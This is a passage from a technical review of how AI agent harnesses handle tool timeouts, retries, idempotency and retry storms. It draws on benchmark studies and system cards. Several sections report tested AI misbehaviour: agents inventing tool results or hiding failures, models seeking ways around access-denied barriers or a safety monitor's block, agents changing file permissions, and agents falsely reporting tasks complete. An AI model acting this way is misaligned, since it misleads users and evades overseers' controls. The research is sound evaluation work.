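| Response matched to the failure | 98.8% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 100% |

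Matching the response to the failure helped most when the harness had only one attempt, where it beat plain retries by almost 9 points. With five attempts, the lead shrank to less than 1 point. In another comparison, turning off failure classification lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so the extra success didn't come only from trying more often.

Plain retries probably did so well with five attempts because the benchmark redraws its random faults for each attempt, so a harness that keeps retrying will almost always succeed. During a permanent outage, five retries would be no better than one, and switching tools or stopping would matter far more. The benchmark may therefore understate the value of classification in a long outage.

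In other ways, the benchmark favours the new design. Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the rules for responding to them, and they acknowledge that these may match too closely. More importantly, the main experiment used no language model. The 94.1% reported for a model's own reasoning loop came from a scripted imitation, so it can't show how well a real model would choose.

The study also included a small test with a live model and 15 tasks. Only retrying, replanning after every failure, and matching the response to the failure all succeeded in 100% of runs. The study is good evidence that a harness should not treat every failure alike, but it doesn't show that a harness chooses responses better than a capable model does.

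### What a harness must know about a timeout

A harness can retry without another model call, and it applies the same rule every time, whereas many small models tend not to retry. But how well its rules work depends on how accurately it classifies failures, and "timeout" covers several situations that need different responses.

Whether a retry is safe depends partly on whether the request reached the service. If a client times out while connecting, the request almost certainly didn't reach it, and a retry is safe even for a refund. If the client times out while waiting for the reply, the service may already have acted. Woo and colleagues' engine classifies both errors as transient and returns advice to retry, which is fine for lookups but dangerous for payments. They recommend limiting such advice to calls that only read data or that the system is known to protect from duplication, but their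 engine can't check whether a call meets either condition.

The harness must also account for how long the job normally takes. A ten-minute test suite with a two-minute limit will always time out, even if the computer is working normally. For this reason, the engine gives no advice when a command exceeds its own time limit. The right response is usually a longer limit, a smaller job or a background task.

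A third fact is how many attempts the client library has already made. If the harness doesn't account for them, it may add three retries of its own to each of the library's, which wastes time and puts more load on a struggling service. The harness should also compare failures across runs where it can. If twenty agents lose their connection to the same database within a minute, a permanent fault is much more likely than it would appear from any one conversation.

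Error text is a poor source for most of this information. Woo and colleagues' published rules match phrases such as "timed out", apparently in lower case. If so, they would match the timeout message from version 2 of MCP's Python SDK but not the one from version 1, which capitalizes "Timed". Copying error text into a user message also creates a security risk, because a malicious service could put instructions in its error and the model might treat them as the user's.

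The program that made the call already has most of these facts without reading any text. Woo and colleagues suggest that it should label the type of failure and that the engine should present the label to the model in the most effective form. Their ToolMaze results support labeling, since the client with access to the exact fault did best, but they haven't tested the two steps together. Their client also had advance information about whether a fault was permanent, which a real client wouldn't have.

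The harness usually lacks information about the purpose of the call. If a currency service is down, yesterday's exchange rate may be good enough for a holiday budget but not for an invoice. A harness that automatically switches to an older source could supply an unsuitable rate without anyone noticing, while the model can base the choice on the conversation or check with the user.

The evidence therefore favours dividing the work between the harness and the model. For calls that only read data, the harness can make one or two retries within a fixed time budget. If they fail, it should tell the model how many attempts failed, how long they took, whether the request was sent, whether a repeat is safe, and which other tools are available, so that the model can choose what to do next. The harness should not automatically retry a refund or any other call that changes something after a lost reply,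 unless the receiving service can recognize a duplicate.

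## What agents report when a tool did not answer

Once the retries and substitutes have run out, the agent still has to tell the user something. Suppose a traveller asks for Friday's cheapest fare from Lisbon to Oslo, and the agent's fare search times out. There are five main outcomes:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the failure | "The fare search timed out, so I don't have a price." |
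| It answers from memory and says so | "The search timed out. I'd guess around €180, but I haven't checked." |
| It answers from memory without saying so | "Expect to pay around €180." |
| It invents a tool result | "I found a seat on Friday for €183." |
| It takes an unauthorised route | It finds the real fare by logging in to an airline's site with a password that nobody allowed it to use |

"From memory" means from what the model learned in training, which may be months or years out of date. An unlabelled guess and an invented result both mislead the traveller about where the price came from, but an agent that invents a result also claims that the search succeeded. An agent's use of an unauthorised method to get the price is harder to spot because the price may be correct.

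### Visible and hidden failures

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records, such as bank balances and stock levels. To answer, the model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. Since the records were fictional, the model couldn't know the answers from training. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it withheld the value for a false reason, such as a rule against viewing balances.

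The tests mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a typical business prompt, none of its 86 responses to timeout errors in the main analysis was dishonest. When the tool instead reported success but returned no usable value, the share of dishonest responses ranged from 3.5% for results that broke off early to 45.3% for redacted ones. The 45.3% figure may overstate the danger, because repeating a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" as the answer also counted as fabrication, and most users would notice that.

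Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found more trouble after timeouts. They gave four models 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs. Here are the results for four of their nine faults:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
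| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Kaynar and colleagues' 14.7% fabrication rate doesn't necessarily contradict Sethi and colleagues' zero. Sethi's model had one tool and one error message, so there was little else to report. Kaynar's agents could retry, with a 50% chance of success, or look for the data elsewhere, and they could make mistakes at any later step. A wrong answer counted as fabrication even if it had nothing to do with the timeout, so 14.7% is closer to an upper limit on made-up answers caused by timeouts in those tasks.

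The rate of wrong or unsupported answers also varied by model. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, in 68% and 63% of runs, but Haiku gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 19% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Both studies injected a timeout error instead of a real delay. But a real timeout can become one of the more dangerous hidden failures if the harness or tool handles it badly. For example, if the fare search requests prices from ten airlines and only six have replied when time runs out, it might return those six prices without indicating that four are missing. The agent would then report the cheapest of the six as the cheapest fare. If the harness replaces the error with an empty list, the agent may tell the traveller that there are no flights.

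Kaynar and colleagues tested this difference by changing only what a tool returned at the same point in a task. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. Keeping the word "timeout" in the result is a simple way to avoid some made-up answers.

### AgentCheck's record and replay tests

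Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present an open-source tool that lets developers look for these failures in their own agents. It sits between an agent and an MCP server and works in four steps:

1. It runs the agent with working tools and records every response.
2. It runs the same task again with the recorded responses, but alters one of them. If the agent now makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
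3. The developer adds a possible fix, such as an automatic retry, and AgentCheck repeats the run with the same fault.
4. Fixed rules determine whether the checks that failed in the second run now pass. A language model adds further labels, such as whether the agent expressed uncertainty, but these don't affect the verdict.

AgentCheck sends new calls to the real tool, which avoids the problem that stops Chronicle's replays when an agent retries once too often. But a test could then change real data, so AgentCheck is best used with read-only or sandboxed servers.

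The testing tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults affect how a tool runs: a timeout, a server error, a refused permission and a changed field name. Four affect the data, which may be stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The last four are security problems: hidden instructions in a result, a poisoned tool description, a planted false claim and an attempt to make the agent leak data. To pass a timeout scenario, the agent must acknowledge the problem without making up a result.

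Mazumder and Lia tested five agents, two of which used Gemini 2.5 Flash in different harnesses:

| Agent | Timeouts (of 10) | Stale data (of 10) | Empty results (of 10) | All faults (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 5 | 9 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple tool calling | 10 | 5 | 5 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-and-act loop | 10 | 6 | 5 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 5 | 1 | 89 |
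| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 77 |

Four of the five agents passed every timeout scenario, and all five did worst on faulty data. This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that models handle a failure much better when the tool reports it.

Llama was the exception. In one scenario, a tool that checks a schedule setting timed out, and Llama told the user that the setting was valid. An automatic retry raised Llama's timeout score from 3 to 10 without making Llama more honest, because the second call succeeded and provided a real result to report. Combining the retry with the other fixes gave only 6 passes.

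Small differences between these scores may be noise. Llama passed 5 of 10 permission scenarios in the main comparison but 3 of 10 in the unmodified runs of the experiment that tested fixes. The timeout results are also weak evidence of how agents handle waiting. Mazumder and Lia describe the fault as a delay longer than the agent's time limit, but in their walkthrough the agent simply receives a 408 timeout error instead of the normal response.

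### OpenAI's tests with broken tools

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes its safety tests. Several of OpenAI's cards include a test in which a model needs to search the web but can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier models made up information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks where the tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a browsing test with broken tools, GPT-5's thinking model gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the older o3. This suggests that models can learn to admit failure, although the test closely resembled the training.

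OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports almost no further progress. When every call to the browsing tool returned an error, the deception rate was 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 9.4% for its predecessor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test in which the search tool is unavailable and the model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In an updated version of the test, added to the card on 22 September, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

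The text gives these results as ratios and shows the rates only in charts. A tenfold difference could mean 10% against 1% or 1% against 0.1%, which matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with fares. None of the tests made the model wait, and the newer results can't extend the 2025 series because failing to mention a broken tool and giving a deceptive response are different measures.

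The requested format can also make it hard for an agent to say that data is missing. In a related test, OpenAI asked models questions about images it had removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 54% of the time when the format was flexible and 89% when it was strict, such as when the prompt required only an integer. GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer about 34% of the time in both cases, so the effect depends on the model. A harness that requires a number for the fare should also accept an empty field with a reason.

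### Unauthorised workarounds

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and unsuitable sources. Some agents guessed results, ran unrequested simulations or switched to another source, and hid the failure. Switching sources may be acceptable if the agent discloses it, but not if the user or operator has ruled out the new source.

OpenAI tested whether models respect barriers such as access-denied errors. In one set of simulated office tasks where the model had just met such a barrier, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

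In another test, a second model blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while Astra never did. Retrying is often the right response to a timeout, but here retrying meant ignoring an explicit refusal.

Kaynar and colleagues' results show why a success score can be misleading. When they let agents change the permissions on files the agents had been denied access to, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 10% to 82%. The experiment allowed this repair, but on a company's system the same action could bypass a deliberate restriction.

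None of these experiments isolates delay as the cause of a workaround. OpenAI's two tests began with a refusal, and a timeout doesn't indicate that anything is forbidden. An agent might be more likely to try another route after a timeout, or it might just retry. To find out, a tester could make the same forbidden route available after a timeout, a refusal and a normal response, and compare how often the agent takes it.

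### Giving the agent a way to admit failure

Sethi and colleagues read the default prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool failed. They then added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. This cut dishonest responses across all faults from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, with no way to declare a failure, cut them only to 6.5%.

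The harness can read the status line and withhold the fare when the search has failed. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable result. Developers would need to test the instruction on working tools to find out.

Kaynar and colleagues had less success with a general instruction never to make up a value. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't fall when a tool returned only partial results, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

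They also tried a monitor, which combined a stronger model with checks written in ordinary code. One check searches the tool results for the answer's main values. In the flight example, it would catch an invented €183 because no tool returned that number. The monitor lowered wrong or unsupported answers to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%, but required about six extra model calls per run. It was much less effective when tools returned partial results, because a fare taken from an incomplete list does appear in the tool's output.

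### Scoring guesses and honest failures

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else, so an honest report of a timeout scores zero, the same as a wrong guess. Suppose a fare lookup times out, the benchmark accepts any fare within 10% of the true one, and the model's guesses fall in that range 30% of the time. Guessing then earns 0.3 points on average, more than the model would get for admitting the failure.

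A penalty for wrong answers can change this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns on average

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*).

An honest report scores zero points. Guessing has a higher expected score only if the model's probability of being right, *q*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 80% with a penalty of four points.

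The penalty still misses lucky guesses and unauthorised logins, because the fare is correct in both cases. Kaynar and colleagues' scoring, which separates honest failures from wrong answers, misses them too. To catch them, a tester has to check whether a tool returned the fare, whether the answer describes its source accurately, and whether the agent had permission for every action.

Those checks shouldn't penalise every answer given without a tool. Some agents in MCP-Injector's tests bypassed a tool, which isn't always a mistake, since a model can split a hotel bill without a calculator or give the rough distance from Lisbon to Oslo without a search. But it can't get Friday's fare or today's date from its training. Two models in ChaosLLM guessed the date wrongly when their clock was unreachable.

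For facts that change, an estimate labelled as unchecked is useful if the user can accept some error. "Around €180, but I haven't checked" may be enough for someone deciding whether they can afford a trip, but not for someone about to book. An agent that passes the number to a booking tool may also leave out the warning.

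## Timeouts that hide a completed action

When a refund request times out, it may never have reached the payment company, it may still be in progress, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. The harness gets the same timeout in all three cases.

Suppose a shop's agent charges 1,000 customers and 20 of the calls time out. Twelve of those charges went through and eight did not, but the timeouts don't show the agent which.

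| What the agent does with all 20 | The 12 that went through | The 8 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the customers again | 12 duplicate charges | 8 correct charges |
| Assumes success | Correct | 8 unpaid orders |
| Refunds everyone to start afresh | 12 cancelled charges | 8 refunds to people who never paid |
| Checks the payment company's records, then charges whoever is missing | Correct | Correct, if none of the 8 is still in progress |

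The mistakes in the first three rows come from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which lists eight for agents that act on outside systems. The other five have different causes, such as two agents overwriting the same document. Trofimov and Novikov argue that an unknown outcome can lead to only these three, because a program that doesn't know what happened can repeat the action, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it. It can also wait or ask, which does no new damage but doesn't finish the job by itself.

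### Keys, records and reconciliation

A program can easily do something at most once, by never retrying, or at least once, by retrying until a confirmation arrives. Doing it exactly once is harder, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains. For the shoe refund, a careful harness would work like this:

1. Before the first attempt, it gives the refund an identifier, which every later attempt will reuse.
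2. It saves a record to disk with the identifier, the amount and the status "started".
3. It sends the request with the identifier as an idempotency key, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat.
4. When the confirmation arrives, it changes the status to "done".
5. If no confirmation arrives, or if the harness restarts and finds a record that still reads "started", it resends the request with the same key or looks up the refund in the payment company's records. The lookup is called reconciliation.

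The harness has to record the request before sending it. If it sent the refund first and then crashed, it would restart with no sign that a refund might exist. But a crash after recording the request and before sending it leaves a record of a request that was never sent. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, therefore keeps "no dispatch" separate from "no effect" and requires evidence from the target system before it counts an action as done. Even a record that reads "not sent yet" doesn't rule out a refund, because another process may be about to send the request.

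According to the payment company Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response once it has begun to carry out a request. A later request with the same key and details gets the saved response instead of causing a second charge, and one with the same key but different details gets an error. In the example above, the agent could resend all 20 charges with their original keys, getting 12 saved responses and making 8 new charges.

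Stripe may delete an idempotency key after 24 hours, and then treats a request that reuses it as new, while Amazon Pay keeps keys indefinitely. An agent that waits overnight and then all day for a manager's approval could easily pass Stripe's limit. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to look up the charge, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard, and check Stripe's change notifications rather than retry with the old key or a new one.

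An idempotency key can also prevent a duplicate without revealing whether the first request succeeded. If that request ended in a general server error, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the same error to every retry with that key, even if the charge exists. The harness therefore can't use those retries to determine whether the customer has paid.

### Preventing duplicates without learning the outcome

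Xu measured this gap in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* using a small runtime (the part of a harness that carries out actions). The runtime had all the safeguards above, plus a permission check and a log that reveals tampering. It could add an alert, create or update a support ticket, or change a case's state.

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each platform, 4,000 were clean runs, and the rest tested faults, missing safeguards and restarts. There were ten classes of fault:

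| Where the problem arises | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Invalid or out-of-date permission; a crash after the runtime reserves the action; a crash just before the action takes place |
| After the action | A lost or late reply; a crash before the runtime records completion |
| In the runtime's own records | An error while saving evidence; an error while marking the action complete; tampering with the evidence |
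| At other times | A pause or sudden stop; a second delivery of the same request |

Three simpler versions of the runtime had no saved record of each action and no way to detect a repeat. In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a second delivery, each of these versions repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never repeated it.

Xu then switched off reconciliation and left everything else in place. The runtime still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. With reconciliation, it could determine this every time.

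The figures for lost and late replies come from the extra trials with receipts, which Xu designed after seeing the first results and ran with the same recorded inputs. Here are both sets of results, with the last two columns from the extra trials on Linux:

| Version of the runtime | Repeated actions after a crash or second delivery | Repeated actions after a lost or late reply | Unknown outcomes after a lost or late reply |
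|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The results on Windows were the same, except that one trial without reconciliation failed to start.

Removing the saved action records caused no duplicates, because the target system still recognised repeats. But in all 170 relevant trials, an action had taken place and the runtime had no record of completing it. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

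The 66 repeats were all alerts and ticket updates. None of the 34 case changes happened twice, because the target system changed a case only if it was still in its old state. A shop could get similar protection by allowing a refund only while the order's status is "returned, not yet refunded". The count of 66 also overstates the harm, because more than half were ticket updates, and writing the same text to a ticket twice may leave it looking the same. A second alert is an extra record that somebody may act on.

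Together, these safeguards slowed the runtime to about one-seventh of the simplest version's speed, from 20.6 to 3.0 actions per second on Windows and from 319 to 42 on Linux. On Windows, the median action took only about 91 milliseconds longer, which is little next to the 2.7 seconds that Sreenivasa's agents typically waited for each model reply, but at the 95th percentile the full version took 1.3 seconds longer. Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard contributed, and the Windows machine saved its data to an external USB drive.

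This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its code and full data are not public. The same person built the runtime, the faults and the target system. Both platforms reused the same recorded responses from only 24 cases, so the agreement between them doesn't independently confirm the result. The main result is also partly true by design, since a runtime that never queries the target system can hardly determine what happened there. Still, the study shows in working code that preventing duplicates and learning the outcome are separate tasks.

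### How an agent can defeat a key

Because Xu fixed the model's outputs in advance, every retry was identical to the original request. A live model may word a retry differently. Xu's runtime built each key from an action identifier and a fingerprint of the request's contents. If an agent changed the note on a refund from "too small" to "wrong size", both the fingerprint and the key would change. The target system also checked for conflicting requests within the same action, but no trial tested that check against a reworded retry.

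An agent that makes up its own reference number can defeat a key even more easily. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicate transfers. In 10 trials, the harness restored a checkpoint saved earlier in the run after the transfer had gone through. Each time, the agent repeated the transfer with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a new payment. This happened in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

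A model can choose the wrong key even when the prompt gives the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models what to do after a timeout in four software tasks, such as publishing a release. The prompt gave the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. In some versions, it also listed an invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt listed no other. When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, chose the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", it reused the original in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly, so the weakness is limited to one model and a misleading label. But a stray key from an old log could plausibly end up in an agent's context.

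The harness can avoid these problems by creating the key itself, if it can tell when two requests are meant to be the same action. The obvious way is to compare their contents. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, worked out how well this would have done in recorded runs where agents wrote code to use simulated apps, mostly a shopping site. The code had failed after some of its actions took effect, and the agent then rewrote it and continued. Most of the failures were ordinary programming errors, not timeouts, but they also left the agent with a half-finished job.

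In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did something harmful while recovering, such as placing an order again. Keys based on the contents of each request would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30, depending on how strict the comparison was. They couldn't catch a wrong order that the agent placed for the first time. In one task, an agent saved the same address repeatedly under new names, and only the loosest comparison would have recognised the duplicates.

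The same keys would also have blocked necessary actions in 30 cases. For example, an agent that emptied its cart after a rejected order had to add the same product again. In a separate trial with 17 cases and one small model, the researchers let the model supply the identifiers. This didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated action a new identifier. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

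A better key comes from the business event behind the request. Stripe suggests a shopping cart ID, for example. For the shoes, the harness could use the return number, which stays the same however the model words the request. If the customer later returns a second, identical pair, that return has its own number and the refund goes through.

### Requests that finish after the check

Xu's lost and late replies all came after the action had taken place, so reconciliation could find it. Reconciliation can miss a request that is still in progress. Suppose that 3 of the 8 missing charges in the example are in a queue at the payment company. The agent checks, finds no charge for any of the 8, and charges all 8 again, so 3 customers pay twice once the queue clears.

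*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows why no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate action. An agent that always finishes the job when its original request is lost must resend the request at some point, say within ten minutes. If the original isn't lost but takes an hour, every check during those ten minutes gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent resends the request and the action happens twice.

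The argument has an exception for services with a known maximum processing time. If a request can take up to *D* seconds, and new records take up to *L* seconds to appear in searches, the agent can safely check

*D* + *L*

seconds after it sent the request. With a 90-second maximum and a search index that lags by two minutes, that is three and a half minutes. Few APIs publish such a maximum.

Li also tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar jobs, in 25,930 runs. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. Agents that never sent the request again almost always avoided a duplicate, for example by asking a human operator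 what had happened.

The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that they could look up, but only 13% of those that they couldn't. They usually asked the operator if they had no way to check whether an action had gone through, but when they could look it up, they trusted an empty result that had come too early.

Four of the models also took part in a comparison of waiting with idempotency keys, on a simulated clock. In one set of runs, the original request always took effect after 90 seconds, and in another the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours:

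| Approach | Exactly one action, 90-second delay | Exactly one action, variable delay | Average run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| The harness waits 5 minutes before checking | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| The harness waits an hour before checking | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys, and the harness adds them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

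Waiting works well when the delay is short and predictable, but idempotency keys work much better when it is unpredictable. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

When a client layer automatically and silently resent every timed-out request, the share of runs with exactly the right actions fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate existed before any sign of a problem reached the model. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so users were unlikely to find out about the duplicate.

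Li injected these faults on purpose, so the percentages don't predict how often a real shop would charge someone twice. The agents were also told to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates became more common, mainly among the weaker models in cases where a check could have revealed the outcome.

An agent can use a key only if the service accepts one, and MCP has no standard way to advertise this. A tool can be labelled as safe to call again, but that label has no field for a key, and no label specifies how to look up an outcome. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers for their catalogue of mistakes. About a quarter of the tools had no labels. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, nearly half had none. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so some may handle repeats better than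 their labels suggest.

MCP's Tasks feature helps only once the harness has a task ID. If the reply containing the ID gets lost, the harness again has no way to determine whether the job has started.

### Failing open and failing closed

A harness may also be unable to confirm that the agent has permission to act. It can then go ahead anyway, which is called failing open, or refuse, which is called failing closed.

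In Xu's trials with invalid or out-of-date permission, the version that failed open carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while the versions that failed closed carried out none. The simplest fail-closed version was no slower than the fail-open one in this test.

But these trials didn't include a permission service that times out. Refusing is always right when a permission is invalid, but during an outage the harness would also refuse many legitimate requests. Xu's fail-closed versions didn't block any valid action in 1,000 clean trials each, but the permission check was working throughout. A ten-minute outage could hold up every refund for ten minutes, which is probably acceptable because the shop can pay them later and may struggle to recover money it sent by mistake. Failing open does little harm for a tool that only looks up the shop's opening hours.

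Failing closed helps much less once the request has gone out. Xu's full version did not mark an action complete until it had saved evidence of it, but it saved that evidence only after sending the request. When Xu injected errors into the saving step, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved. In a shop, a customer might already have received a refund that the harness still listed as unfinished.

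*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes the same choice for the record that a harness writes before sending a request. By default, the harness fails closed and doesn't send the request if it can't write the record. Under the fail-open policy, it sends the request anyway, and the operator accepts the risk of a duplicate. If a crash leaves an attempt without a result, the run stops until an operator decides what to do. Abandoning the old attempts and retrying could repeat every action that was in progress, so a crash during five payments could cause up to five duplicates. If the payment company accepts idempotency keys, the harness can resend all five payments with their original keys while those are still valid.

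## How retries spread a slowdown

An idempotency key stops a retry from repeating an action, but the service still has to receive and answer the extra request. Retries from one agent add little load, but thousands of agents retrying against the same slow database can turn a brief slowdown into an outage for everyone who uses it.

### How attempts multiply

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a client makes up to *r* retries. The client always makes the first attempt. It makes the second with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected number of attempts per request is

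1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ʳ = (1 − *p*ʳ⁺¹) / (1 − *p*).

If a client makes up to two retries and half of all attempts fail, each call produces an average of 1.75 attempts. The service therefore gets 75% more requests when it is already failing half of them.

Several programs may retry the same request. A client library may make three attempts, the MCP server that uses the library may make its own call three times, and the model may call the tool three times. During a full outage, one step of the task then produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* has a similar example in which three layers make four attempts each, which makes 64 requests. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, for a total of 243.

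*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) raises the formula above to the power of the number of layers to get an upper limit on the average number of attempts in a chain of services. For three layers and *p* = 0.5, the limit is about 5.4. But if only the last service fails, and its failures are independent, the average is 2, because an outer layer retries only after all three inner attempts have failed. The three layers together then behave like one client with up to 27 attempts.

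| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests, one layer with two retries | Average requests, three such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

Stacked retries add almost no load when failures are scattered, but they add a lot during an outage, when they are least likely to help. A test that makes a random 10% of calls fail would show no difference between one layer of retries and three.

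Amazon's usual advice for operations that use few resources is to retry at a single point in the stack. The harness in *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, follows this advice for web tools by passing errors to the model instead of retrying calls automatically. For the model's own API, it has three layers of retries: a retry setting of 5 for each request, up to two attempts for a batch process that fails, and up to three automatic resumes from a saved checkpoint.

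### Overload that outlasts its cause

Google describes a backend that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients resend those a second later, along with the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, and 300 the second after that. Engineers call this a retry storm. Even if new requests fall to 9,000 a second, the overload may continue, because handling requests that will fail can use up the capacity the backend needs to recover.

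A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) built the concept into a general framework, and Brooker (2021) describes such systems as "down but up". Timeouts can produce this state even in a server that never crashes. Once the wait in the queue exceeds the clients' timeout, the server works on requests whose clients have already timed out, while their retries join the back of the queue. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) models a server that receives an average of 9.5 requests a second from clients with a 9-second timeout. In the failed state, the queue stays full and the server does almost no useful work long after the original disturbance has ended.

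Operators often deliberately run systems close to this danger because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so. Retries sustained more than half of them. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a small slowdown becomes a long outage. *Analyzing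 metastable failures* (2025), whose authors work at a large cloud company, calls such failures rare and credits retries, load balancing and similar mechanisms with preventing or containing the vast majority of failures.

### The model as a retrying layer

Unlike a client library, a model has no fixed number of retries or set pauses between them unless the harness imposes them. After a timeout, the agents in Kraishan's tests sometimes called the same tool three or more times in a row.

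Each of these retries also needs another model call, which resends the conversation, including the record of what failed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which failed attempts left in the context make later ones less likely to succeed, and proves that clearing the context before a retry reduces the number of attempts in that model. Real models don't always fit that assumption. For example, removing the failed call made Woo and colleagues' Llama models worse at stopping.

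Extra recovery steps can also use up the time they were meant to save. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, found more mentions of timeouts in the run with the recovery configuration than in the one without it. According to the study, accumulated timeouts leave an agent with fewer useful tool results for the same cost and can lead it to answer before checking its work.

With long contexts, retries also put a heavy load on the service that runs the model. Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded vLLM, a program for serving models, on a single GPU in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. Prompts of about 12,000 tokens arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, then at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then at 60% again for 12 minutes. Each client stopped waiting after two minutes and, in the runs with retries, tried up to three more times.

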